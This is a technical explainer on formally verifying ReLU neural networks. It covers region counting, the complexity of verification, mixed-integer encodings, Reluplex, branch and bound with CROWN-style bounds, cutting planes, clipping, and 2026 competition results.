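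The first two definitions depend on how the network is built, while the other four depend only on the function it computes. Confusing the definitions has caused errors. Stargalla and colleagues note that one published algorithm meant to count closed connected regions cannot do so, but would count open ones after a small change.

A proof by enumeration has to check five regions here. The two half-lines need no LPs of their own because they lie on the edges of larger regions, whose LPs already cover them.

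### How hard it is to count them

The formula for one layer requires general position, so it does not make counting easy for every network. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard for networks with one hidden layer, under all six definitions. It is therefore at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. Counting is hard even for some simple-looking networks, such as those built from a graph with one input for each node and, for each edge, one unit that computes ReLU(xi − xj) for the nodes it joins. Each region of such a network corresponds to a way of putting an arrow on every edge without creating a cycle, and counting those is a known #P-complete problem.

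Deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region is easy. A crease in the output can disappear only if several units switch along the same hyperplane and cancel out, which is quick to check. With two hidden layers, the question is NP-complete under the four definitions based on the function. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if the formula has no solution, and otherwise has a small bump near each solution. Checking whether two networks with two hidden layers compute the same function is therefore equally hard. Under the two definitions based on patterns, the answer is "yes" whenever some first-layer unit depends on the input.

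Settling for an approximate count doesn't make the problem much easier. Stargalla and colleagues proved that, for networks with d inputs and three or more hidden layers, approximating the count within a factor larger than 1/(2^d + 1) is NP-hard under the four function-based definitions.

### How hard it is to find a counterexample

A verifier has to determine whether any region contains a counterexample, which does not require counting the regions. This problem is in NP, because anyone given the right activation pattern can confirm the counterexample by solving one LP. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, by translating 3-SAT into a verification problem. The task in 3-SAT is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true", requires at least one of its three conditions to hold.

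A benchmark called SAT ReLU, in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses this translation to test verifiers on problems with known answers. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v units, and two outputs. Each input lies between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause above becomes the unit

ReLU(1 − x1 − (1 − x2) − x3)

which is 1 if all three conditions fail and 0 if at least one holds. The first output, y1, can then be 1 minus the sum of the clause units. For inputs of 0 and 1, it equals 1 exactly when every clause holds.

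Fractions would allow cheating. The four clauses "x1 or x2", "x1 or not x2", "not x1 or x2" and "not x1 or not x2" cannot all be true. But if both inputs are 1/2, each clause unit computes ReLU(1 − 1/2 − 1/2) = 0, so y1 is 1. The second output prevents this. One suitable choice, with two units per variable, is

y2 = the sum over all variables of ReLU(xi) − ReLU(2·xi − 1)

Each term is 0 when xi is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. The benchmark contains 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. They have 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable.

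A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could thus be used to solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP quickly. This is true even if the networks have only one hidden layer. But the translation from 3-SAT needs a separate input for every variable, so it does not show how hard verification is when a network has many units and few inputs.

### Networks with few inputs

Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, the time needed to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with the number of units. Their algorithm is plain enumeration: it lists the regions, of which there are about n^d/d! at most, and solves one LP in each for every inequality in the property. For n units, d inputs, m outputs and k inequalities on the output, the running time is at most

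k · O(m · d² · n^(d + 2) / d!) · (the time for one LP)

A faster algorithm for linear programming would shrink only the last factor, not the number of regions.

They proved a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which can be much deeper. Such a network stores a list of affine functions, takes the minimum of each of several groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The points where two of the stored functions are equal form a hyperplane, and these hyperplanes divide the input space into regions. Within each region the order of the functions is fixed, so a single function determines the output. N functions give fewer than N² hyperplanes, and the algorithm solves LPs in the regions they form.

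This advantage is limited because a lattice network has to store every affine function it uses, whereas a folded network can produce exponentially many from a few units. Rewriting the folded network as a lattice would make it exponentially larger. Ferlez and Shoukry stress that they measure difficulty by the size of the network rather than by the complexity of the function.

For ordinary deep networks, Serra and colleagues' upper bound supports a weaker conclusion. If the number of inputs d and the number of layers L are both fixed, there are at most about n^(L·d) regions, so enumeration still takes polynomial time. But a large exponent can make enumeration impractical, and with five inputs and six layers the exponent is 30.

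*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid having d, the number of inputs, in the exponent, even for one hidden layer. The proof starts from a graph problem called Multicolored Clique, in which each node has one of k colours and the task is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes are joined. Trying all combinations takes roughly n^k steps for n nodes. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to k for any algorithm. The paper translates this problem into a question about whether a network's output is ever positive, using a number of inputs proportional to k. If the conjecture is true, the exponent for verification must therefore grow at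 least in proportion to d, and enumeration is close to the best possible method in the worst case. Earlier hardness proofs let the number of inputs grow freely, so they did not rule out an algorithm without d in the exponent.

However, the worst case is a poor guide to how hard a particular proof will be. For example, suppose we want to prove that the output of the folded network with twenty layers never exceeds 1 when the input is between 0 and 1. Enumeration would have to solve more than a million LPs. But a single layer has only two linear pieces on that interval, and checking both shows that its output also stays between 0 and 1. Since all twenty layers are the same, the network's output stays in that range too, which proves the property for every region without enumerating them.

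## How do mixed-integer programs avoid listing the regions?

A verifier can put every region of a network into one optimisation problem without listing them. The problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here those variables can only be 0 or 1, and each shows whether a particular ReLU unit is off or on.

### Four inequalities per unit

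Let z be the sum coming into a unit and h the unit's output. Suppose that z stays between a lower bound l and an upper bound u over the whole input set. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, meaning that the bounds do not settle whether it is on or off. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable unit a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

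- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a is 0, then h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, so the output must be exactly 0. Since h ≥ z, the sum cannot be positive. If a is 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so the output must equal z, and since h ≥ 0, the sum cannot be negative. In both cases the remaining inequality adds nothing. The four inequalities therefore allow exactly the outputs a ReLU can produce, as Gokavarapu also proves.

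The input to a later unit is a weighted sum of earlier outputs plus a bias, so it enters the program as a linear equation. Each assignment of values to the 0-1 variables corresponds to one activation pattern, and the program covers all of them. Fixing an assignment leaves only linear equations and inequalities, which form the LP for that pattern's region. If no input has that pattern, the LP has no solution. For an ACAS Xu network, the program needs at most 300 of these 0-1 variables and 1,200 inequalities, although the variables allow about 2 × 10^90 assignments.

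In the small network on the square, the sums are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and both lie between −2 and 2. The program maximises h1 + h2, where

- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ z1, h1 ≤ 2·a1 and h1 ≤ z1 + 2·(1 − a1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ z2, h2 ≤ 2·a2 and h2 ≤ z2 + 2·(1 − a2)

Setting a1 = 1 and a2 = 0 gives h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = 0, which reduces the program to the LP for the top triangle. The maximum over all four assignments is 2, as before.

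### The triangle relaxation

The 0-1 variables make the program hard to solve. Without the whole-number requirement, a1 and a2 can take any value from 0 to 1, and the program becomes a single LP. Every solution the original program allowed is still allowed, so the LP's maximum is an upper bound on the original maximum. The LP is called a relaxation of the original program.

To see what it allows, add the two inequalities that contain a:

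h ≤ 2·a and h ≤ z + 2 − 2·a give 2·h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, this describes a triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2), where the first coordinate is z and the second is h. The two lower sides are the graph of the ReLU, and the upper side joins its ends. Every point of the triangle is possible, since a can be set to h/2. For general bounds, the upper side is

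h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

No smaller convex set contains the whole graph between l and u.

For the small network, the triangles give

y = h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

One LP proves that y is at most 3 in all four regions. This improves on the bound of 4 from treating the units separately, but it does not prove that y is at most 2.5. The LP reaches 3 at (1, 0), with both 0-1 variables equal to 0.75 and each unit's output equal to 1.5 instead of 1.

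An integer-programming solver closes such gaps by fixing one variable at 0, then at 1, and solving the relaxation each time. With a1 = 0, the bound drops to 2, so one LP settles the bottom and left triangles together. With a1 = 1, the bound is still 3, so the solver has to split again. The solver avoids listing the regions whenever a bound settles many of them at once.

The solver can also add inequalities. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the triangle is the best relaxation only if nothing is known about z beyond its bounds. Here z1 = x1 + x2 and x1 ≤ 1, so h1 ≤ 1 + x2 everywhere on the square. Likewise, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property without splitting. A unit with many inputs has very many such inequalities, so solvers add only some of them.

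### Why tight bounds matter

The encoding is exact for any valid l and u, but wider bounds make the relaxation looser. If l and u are −10 and 10 instead of −2 and 2, the upper side of each triangle becomes h ≤ z/2 + 5, and the bound on y rises from 3 to 11. The full program would still return 2, but the relaxation would help the solver less.

Tight bounds can also remove 0-1 variables, and each removal halves the number of assignments. If l is at least zero, the unit is always on and h = z. If u is at most zero, the unit is always off and h = 0.

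Bounds that are too tight can invalidate the proof. If someone entered 0.5 as the upper bound for both units, the program would exclude, without warning, every input that gives either unit a value above 0.5. Its maximum would fall to 1, and it would appear to prove the false claim that y never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest way to compute bounds is interval arithmetic, which takes the worst case for each incoming value and adds them up. On a box of inputs, this is exact for the first layer. In later layers it overestimates, because it assumes all units in the previous layer can reach their extremes at the same time. Solving an LP for each bound is slower but gives tighter results. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use LPs only for units it leaves unstable.

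They measured how much the choice of bounds matters on a handwritten-digit classifier. Checking whether any small change to an image could alter its label took 3.5 seconds on average, almost all of it spent computing bounds. When they computed the bounds for all possible images instead of the small box around the one being checked, the average rose to 58 seconds, not counting an hour spent once on computing the bounds. Several earlier programs had used a single constant M for each unit, with −M and M as its bounds. With that change, the average rose to 4,598 seconds. For a unit whose sum lies between −1 and 9, the constant would be 9, and the relaxation would allow an output of up to 4.5 when the sum is zero, compared with 0.9 for separate bounds.

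### Reluplex

Early in 2017, integer programming looked like a poor way to verify networks. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks to Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi answered three in about a second but ran out of time on the other five. Its logs showed that it failed whenever it had to split a query into cases.

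Their own program, Reluplex, solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that repeatedly adjusts variables until they satisfy the constraints. Reluplex treats a unit's sum and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent. It then fixes one mismatch at a time, and splits on a unit only after fixing it five times.

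The paper's worked example asks whether ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1:

1. All variables start at 0, so the output is too small. Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units, so the first unit's output also becomes 0.5. This disagrees with its incoming sum, which is still 0.
3. Reluplex raises that sum to 0.5. The sum is x, so x must be 0.5 too.
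4. The second unit now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, as a ReLU should. All the constraints hold, and x = 0.5 answers the question without a single split.

Proving that no such input exists takes more work, because Reluplex has to rule out every case. It tightens bounds as it goes, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units was enough for the bounds to settle the rest. Proving property 3 on 42 networks took about eight hours and 52,080 splits in total, or roughly 1,240 splits per network. Property 1 covers a larger set of inputs and was much harder. Reluplex proved it on 41 of the 45 networks, with 1.5 million splits and about 110 hours, and timed out on the other four.

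### Image classifiers

Later that year, Tjeng and colleagues used integer programming to find the smallest change to a digit image that would make a classifier choose a particular wrong label. When the size of a change was measured by the pixel that changed most, their program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the published times for Reluplex.

They also computed, for the first time, exactly how often a digit classifier fails when every pixel can change by up to 10% of its range. One classifier failed on 4.38% of the test images, including those it got wrong without any change. Previously, a search for counterexamples had given a lower bound of 4.11%, and proofs had given an upper bound of 5.82%. The test took about ten hours on eight processors. For a similar classifier and changes of up to 40%, the search found counterexamples for 39% of the images, but the true figure was 49%.

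The number of unstable units explained the running times much better than the size of the network did. These are the averages for digit classifiers with changes of up to 10%:

| Network and training | Units | Unstable units | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained to make proofs easier | 48,064 | 312 | 46 |
| Small convolutional, trained the same way | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
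| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial images | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| Two layers of 200, trained on adversarial images | 400 | 55 | 3.7 |
| One layer of 500, trained with a different proof method | 500 | 298 | 312 |

Adversarial images are altered to fool the network. The second and third networks have the same architecture, but the third took nearly 40 times as long. The verifier also saved time by ruling out any label whose highest possible score was below another label's lowest possible score, since the network could never choose it. This removed an average of nearly seven labels on the large network, but none on the slowest network.

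The largest network tested had 107,496 units and classified small colour photographs. The program reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images. But this network mislabelled 73% of the unaltered photographs, so the result is little evidence that a network of that size can be both accurate and easy to verify. All five networks in the table had also been through some form of robust training. On the network that was slowest to verify, a method based on a different relaxation proved robustness for 372 images on which the integer program ran out of time.

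The properties to be proved also differ between the two papers. A robustness check covers a small box around one image, where bounds can show that most units are either always active or always inactive. The ACAS Xu properties cover much larger ranges of distances, angles and speeds.

### Where integer programming is used now

Neither Reluplex nor Tjeng and colleagues' program was among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. The leading tools pass bounds through the network layer by layer, usually on a graphics processor, and split the problem into cases only when the bounds are inconclusive. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner, α,β-CROWN, still uses integer programming for smaller networks, after computing tight bounds by other means. Another entrant, Bright, can pass subproblems to an integer-programming solver, and Vibecheck includes one among its methods.

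### Counting regions with the same program

Serra and colleagues used a version of the encoding to count regions. Each region has its own assignment of 0s and 1s, so a solver can find all the regions by continuing to search after the first solution.

When a unit's sum is zero, its variable can be either 0 or 1, so the program can count patterns that don't occur. In the earlier example with two layers of three units and no biases, every sum is zero at the input (0, 0). All 64 assignments therefore satisfy the inequalities there, although only seven patterns occur. Serra and colleagues avoid this by maximising the smallest output among the units marked as on, and counting an assignment only if this maximum is positive.

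They counted the regions of digit classifiers with 22 hidden units in two layers. The median time was half a second when the first layer had one unit, but 67 hours when the layers had 19 and 3. The robustness checks on the network with 48,064 units took less than a minute per image. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the count covered all possible images and each robustness check covered a small box around one. Even on the same box, counting would usually take longer, because a verifier can discard thousands of regions with one bound, while a count can skip a pattern only if no input produces it.

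For this reason, *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, describes exact counting by integer programming as impractical for large networks. Memory is less of an obstacle than time. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting needs only polynomial memory for some common definitions of a region. If regions are defined by activation pattern, for example, a program can test the patterns one at a time and keep only a running total.

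Estimating the number of regions takes much less computation than counting them exactly. Serra and Ramalingam add their random parity conditions to the integer program. To require that exactly one of two units is on, they add a1 + a2 = 1. For a larger group, they add one inequality for each combination they want to exclude, which makes 16 inequalities for a group of five. Whenever the solver finds a pattern, the method adds random conditions until one excludes that pattern, then the solver looks for another. The run ends when no pattern is left, and repeating it many times shows how likely the resulting lower bound is to be correct.

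At each step, the solver only has to check whether any pattern remains, a yes-or-no question like the one in verification. This was orders of magnitude faster than exact counting on networks with many regions, but exact counting could be faster on networks with few.

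## How does branch and bound prove many regions at once?

An integer-programming solver saves work by bounding many regions together and splitting the group only when the bound is too weak. This method, branch and bound, also works without an integer program. The leading verifiers use it with bounds and splitting rules designed for neural networks, and can sometimes verify a million regions with one bound.

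### The loop

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several verifiers that had looked unrelated, including Reluplex, were forms of branch and bound. For a property such as "y is at most 2.5", the loop works as follows:

1. Compute an upper bound on y over the whole input set. If it is at most 2.5, the property holds.
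2. Otherwise, try some inputs. If one of them gives a y above 2.5, it is a counterexample and the search ends.
3. Split the problem into two parts. Either fix an unstable unit as off in one part and on in the other, or cut the input box in half.
4. Bound y on each part and discard the parts where the bound is at most 2.5. Take the remaining part with the highest bound and return to step 2.

When no parts remain, the property holds on the whole input set. If time runs out first, the highest bound among the remaining parts is still a valid bound on y, though too weak to prove the property.

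The quality of the bounds matters greatly. Planet, an earlier verifier, used the triangle relaxation but computed the range of each unit's sum only once, at the start. Bunel and colleagues wrote a version that split units in the same way but recomputed all the ranges after every split. This version took about 1.7 seconds on each part, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet, yet solved far more of the ACAS Xu properties in the same total time. Their best version settled 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu properties within an hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours.

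### The tree for the small network

For the small network on the square, the first three bounds are the ones the integer-programming solver found, and splitting the second unit completes the tree:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Regions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 | none |
| First unit off | (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 2 | bottom and left |
| First unit on | (3·x1 + x2)/2 + 1 | 3 | none |
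| Both units on | 2·x1 | 2 | right |
| First unit on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 | top |

The cases form a tree whose leaves are the cases that need no further splitting. Here three leaves cover four regions. The leaf where the first unit is off covers two of them, because its bound holds whether the second unit is on or off.

Branch and bound saves nothing in so small a network, because the tree needs five bounds while enumeration needs only four linear programs. The amount of splitting also depends on the margin by which the property holds. The first bound alone proves that y is at most 3, but proving any limit from 2 up to just below 3 takes the whole tree. When Bunel and colleagues varied this margin in a set of test networks, every method they tried was quick on properties that held or failed by a wide margin and slow on those with a narrow margin.

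### How many regions one bound can settle

In larger networks the saving can be exponential. In the folded network with twenty layers, every layer keeps its output between 0 and 1, and the triangle relaxation is enough to prove this. Each layer computes

t = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

for x between 0 and 1. The first unit is always on. The second is unstable, and the triangle relaxation says that its output h is at least 0 and at least x − 1/2. It is therefore at least the average of the two, x/2 − 1/4, so

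t = 2·x − 4·h ≤ 2·x − 2·x + 1 = 1

The upper side of the triangle is h ≤ x/2, which gives t ≥ 0. The same calculation applies to every later layer, so one bound proves more than a million regions without any splits.

At the other extreme, the bounds may stay too weak until the verifier has fixed every unstable unit, so that each leaf contains at most one region. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network with U unstable units can require 2^U leaves, or about a trillion for 40 units. The verifier also bounds every case that it later has to split, so it computes about twice as many bounds as there are leaves, which is more than plain enumeration would need. Because verification is NP-complete, nobody expects a splitting rule to avoid this worst case for every network.

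### Bounds without linear programs

Solving a linear program for every part is slow. CROWN, a method from 2018, gets a bound by substitution instead. It encloses each unstable unit between two straight lines. The upper line is the upper side of the triangle, and the lower line is h ≥ α·z, where z is the sum coming into the unit and α is a slope between 0 and 1. To find an upper bound on the network's output, CROWN works backwards:

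1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Replace each unstable unit by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
2. The result is an affine function of the sums coming into that layer. Each of those is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so substitute it and repeat the first step.
3. On reaching the input, maximise the resulting affine function over the box by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the larger value.

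In the small network both output weights are positive, so CROWN uses the two upper lines and gets y ≤ x1 + 2, which gives the same bound of 3 as the linear program. The lines depend on the range of each unit's sum, which CROWN computes beforehand, layer by layer, by treating each sum as if it were the output.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, but some give much better bounds. In the folded layer, a slope of 0 gives t ≤ 2·x and a slope of 1 gives t ≤ 2 − 2·x, so the bound on t is 2 in both cases. A slope of 1/2 gives the exact bound, 1. The α-CROWN version adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, in small steps that improve the bound. It can stop at any time because the slopes are valid at every step.

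After a unit is split, CROWN can replace it with its exact formula, but it cannot account for the part now containing fewer inputs. Suppose both units of the small network are on and the verifier needs a lower bound on y. The formula is then y = 2·x1, and CROWN minimizes it over the whole square, which gives −2. Both units are on only in the right triangle, where the minimum is 0.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with multipliers. Both sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, are at least zero in the triangle, so subtracting non-negative multiples of them can only lower the formula:

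y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2)

With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere on the square, so y ≥ 0. β-CROWN includes such a term for every split unit as it works back through the layers, and adjusts the multipliers and slopes together by gradient ascent. Wang and colleagues proved that the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program with triangles and split constraints, if both use the same ranges for the units. Improving the ranges at the same time can give a better bound.

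The multipliers can also reveal splits that contradict each other. If one split requires x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0 and another requires −x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0, no input satisfies both. The two left-hand sides add up to −1, so adding β times each of them to an upper bound lowers it by β. Since β can be arbitrarily large, the bound can fall below any limit, and the verifier can discard the part. With plain CROWN, the loop is not complete unless a linear-programming solver catches such cases.

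### Why this suits graphics processors

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications that are the same for every part, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound a large batch of parts at once. The simplex method is hard to run in parallel because each step depends on the one before.

Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with a verifier based on linear programs on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour for each. The LP-based verifier averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN averaged 509,609 branches in 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6%. The LP-based verifier therefore took about 2.3 seconds per branch, while β-CROWN took less than half a millisecond. Part of the gain comes from β-CROWN's hardware, which an LP solver cannot easily use.

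A better splitting rule also helped. The first rule estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound. The second tests the most promising candidates with quick bounds and keeps the best, which reduced the average to 208,018 branches and 118 seconds. The effect of the multipliers is clearer on a deeper classifier, where an earlier GPU verifier that used CROWN without them averaged 2,455 branches and 106 seconds. β-CROWN with the first splitting rule averaged 205 branches and 6 seconds.

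Linear-programming solvers can also run on GPUs, but Zhou and colleagues found that this did not help. The team needed to solve millions of small problems and could allow only a few steps for each. With a limit of ten steps, Google's solver PDLP failed to return a usable bound in 48% of calls, because its intermediate solutions may violate the constraints. The team's own routine uses multipliers, so it always returns a valid bound. It took 0.0028 seconds per call, compared with about 2.5 seconds for Gurobi, and its average error was below 0.001.

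### Cutting planes

The triangle relaxation treats each unit separately, so it misses relationships between units. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that holds for every real input but excludes some of the relaxation's impossible solutions. The inequalities h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2 are cuts that proved y ≤ 2 in the small network without splitting.

The multipliers in β-CROWN handle only constraints on single units. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduces GCP-CROWN, which extends bound propagation to any linear inequality. It gets its cuts from an integer-programming solver that isn't specialized for neural networks and is slow on large ones.

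*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents BICCOS, a method that derives cuts from parts of the search tree that the verifier has already proved. In the small network, for example, the verifier proves y ≤ 2 for the case where the first unit is on and the second is off. The same bound holds whenever the second unit is off, even if the first is off too. Any counterexample must therefore have the second unit on, and the verifier can add this constraint as a cut to every remaining part.

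### Clipping

A bound that is too weak to prove the property on a whole part may still prove it on most of the part. The first bound on the small network was y ≤ x1 + 2. This is at most 2.5 wherever x1 ≤ 0.5, which is three quarters of the square. Only the strip from x1 = 0.5 to x1 = 1 remains. There both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, so the upper lines become h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4, and

y ≤ 0.8·(z1 + z2) + 0.8 = 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

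This proves the property with two bounds and no splits, instead of the five bounds in the tree.

Zhou and colleagues call this clipping and also use it to update the units' ranges after a split. Verifiers usually keep the ranges they computed at the start, because recomputing them for every part takes too long. On one network with three hidden layers, recomputing took 10 seconds per part, while clipping the input box and reusing the stored lines took 0.3 seconds.

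Their worked example shows why old ranges are a problem. The network computes f = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), where

z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6 and z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7

for x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1. The property is f ≥ 0. Consider the part where the first unit is off. Over the whole box z2 ranges from −13 to 5, so the second unit is unstable. If the verifier keeps this range, even the best multipliers prove only that f is at least −2.78. But z1 is at most zero in this part, so subtracting 5·z1 cannot lower z2:

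z2 ≤ z2 − 5·z1 = 34·x2 − 37 ≤ −3

The second unit is therefore off too, and f is 0. Zhou and colleagues call this calculation complete clipping. Relaxed clipping, a version that needs less computation, only shrinks the box. Since z1 ≤ 0 requires x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 5/7, z2 is at most −2.71 in the smaller box, which also shows that the second unit is off.

In tests on image classifiers, the methods split units. The table gives the number of properties proved and the average number of parts per proved property on two benchmarks. At most 29 properties could hold on OVAL22, and at most 168 on CIFAR-100.

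| Method | OVAL22: proved | OVAL22: parts | CIFAR-100: proved | CIFAR-100: parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 20 | 30,950 | 119 | 1,536 |
| GCP-CROWN with solver's cuts | 25 | 16,615 | not reported | not reported |
| BICCOS | 25 | 12,730 | 121 | 770 |
| β-CROWN with clipping | 22 | 20,191 | 126 | 153 |
| BICCOS with clipping | 27 | 14,033 | 131 | 122 |

Cuts helped more on OVAL22, and clipping helped more on CIFAR-100. The averages understate the improvement, because the average for a method that proves more properties also covers harder ones.

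Reducing the number of parts does not always reduce the running time. On another image classifier, tightening the ranges of 20 units per layer proved 86 properties, with an average of 4,462 parts and 4.2 seconds. Tightening the ranges of every unstable unit lowered the average to 1,882 parts but raised the time to 8.2 seconds, and one of the properties timed out. On lsnc, a benchmark of neural controllers, complete clipping cut the number of parts by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but cut the running time by only 27%.

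### Splitting units or splitting the input

Input splitting also works on the small network. Cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives a bound of 4/3 on the left half and 8/3 on the right half. Cutting the right half at x2 = 0 gives two quarters, each with a bound of exactly 2.5. This again takes five bounds and three leaves.

To prove the tighter limit that y is at most 2, splitting units needs the same three leaves, because the bounds are exact once both units are fixed, but cutting boxes in half never finishes. The line where the second unit switches runs through the corner (1, 1), so that unit stays unstable in the box at that corner, however small the box becomes. If the box has sides of length w, the bound is 2 + w/2, which is always above 2.

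Input splitting has advantages when there are few inputs. Halving a box along one input tightens the range of every unit that depends on that input, in all layers, and each half is still a box, over which an affine function is easy to maximise. Halving each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once makes 32 boxes. Doing the same for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs, would make more than 10^924 boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore splits only units. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, also found that splitting units let them verify convolutional networks with many inputs, on which earlier methods often failed.

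The advantage of splitting inputs on small networks comes partly from choosing the right input. In the 2017 experiments on ACAS Xu, splitting inputs instead of units made little difference by itself. Using quick bounds to choose which input to halve then reduced the number of parts about tenfold.

PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and units on larger ones, while CORA splits both, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues' *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025).

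With input splitting, the number of linear regions no longer indicates how much work is needed, because a box can contain many whole regions and one region can extend across many boxes. The work can also be very uneven across properties. When Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on ACAS Xu with input splitting, it used 7.2 million parts in total, 5.5 million of them for a single property. With complete clipping, that property needed only 112,431 parts, and another property, which had timed out after two minutes, took seven seconds.

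### Networks without flat pieces

Zero is the natural place to split a ReLU because the unit is affine on each side. Other functions have no such point, so GenBaB, the method from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), chooses where to split each one. It also handles operations with several inputs, such as multiplication. Ladner and colleagues list GenBaB, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS among the components of α,β-CROWN.

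Zhou and colleagues tested a small vision transformer, an image classifier with about 76,000 parameters whose layers include the smooth function softmax. Branch and bound proved 59% of the properties without clipping and 61% with it, and clipping reduced the average number of parts from 150 to 85. A network like this has no linear regions to enumerate, so branch and bound can produce proofs for networks where enumeration doesn't apply. But splitting a curved function leaves two shorter curves, and the straight lines that bound them never fit exactly. A property that holds with no margin may therefore remain undecided however long the verifier runs.

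## What sizes of network can be verified today?

The largest network in the field's annual competition has 138 million parameters, and in 2026 the winning tool proved every property set for that network. On two image classifiers with fewer than 4 million parameters each, the same tool left a fifth of the tasks unsettled. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The set of inputs the property covers, the number of unstable units and the margin by which the property holds all matter more.

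### The 2026 competition

In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks, which contained 467 networks and 3,373 tasks. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits averaged 141 seconds. Each team chose one of three rented cloud machines of roughly equal cost, two with a GPU and one with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer cost 150. The best tool on each benchmark then received a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with 18 tasks counted as much as one with 1,080. These are the results for six of the tools:

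| Tool | Place | Hardware | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Tasks settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | GPU | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | GPU | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 3 | GPU | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | GPU | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | CPU | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| nnenum | 11 | CPU | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the tasks. Nearly a third of all tasks came from a single benchmark, a sentence classifier with 128 hidden units, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. Without them its share is 91%.

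SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then bounds the output without splitting the problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Some of that gap may come from its slower hardware, but most of the difficulty in these benchmarks is in proving true properties.

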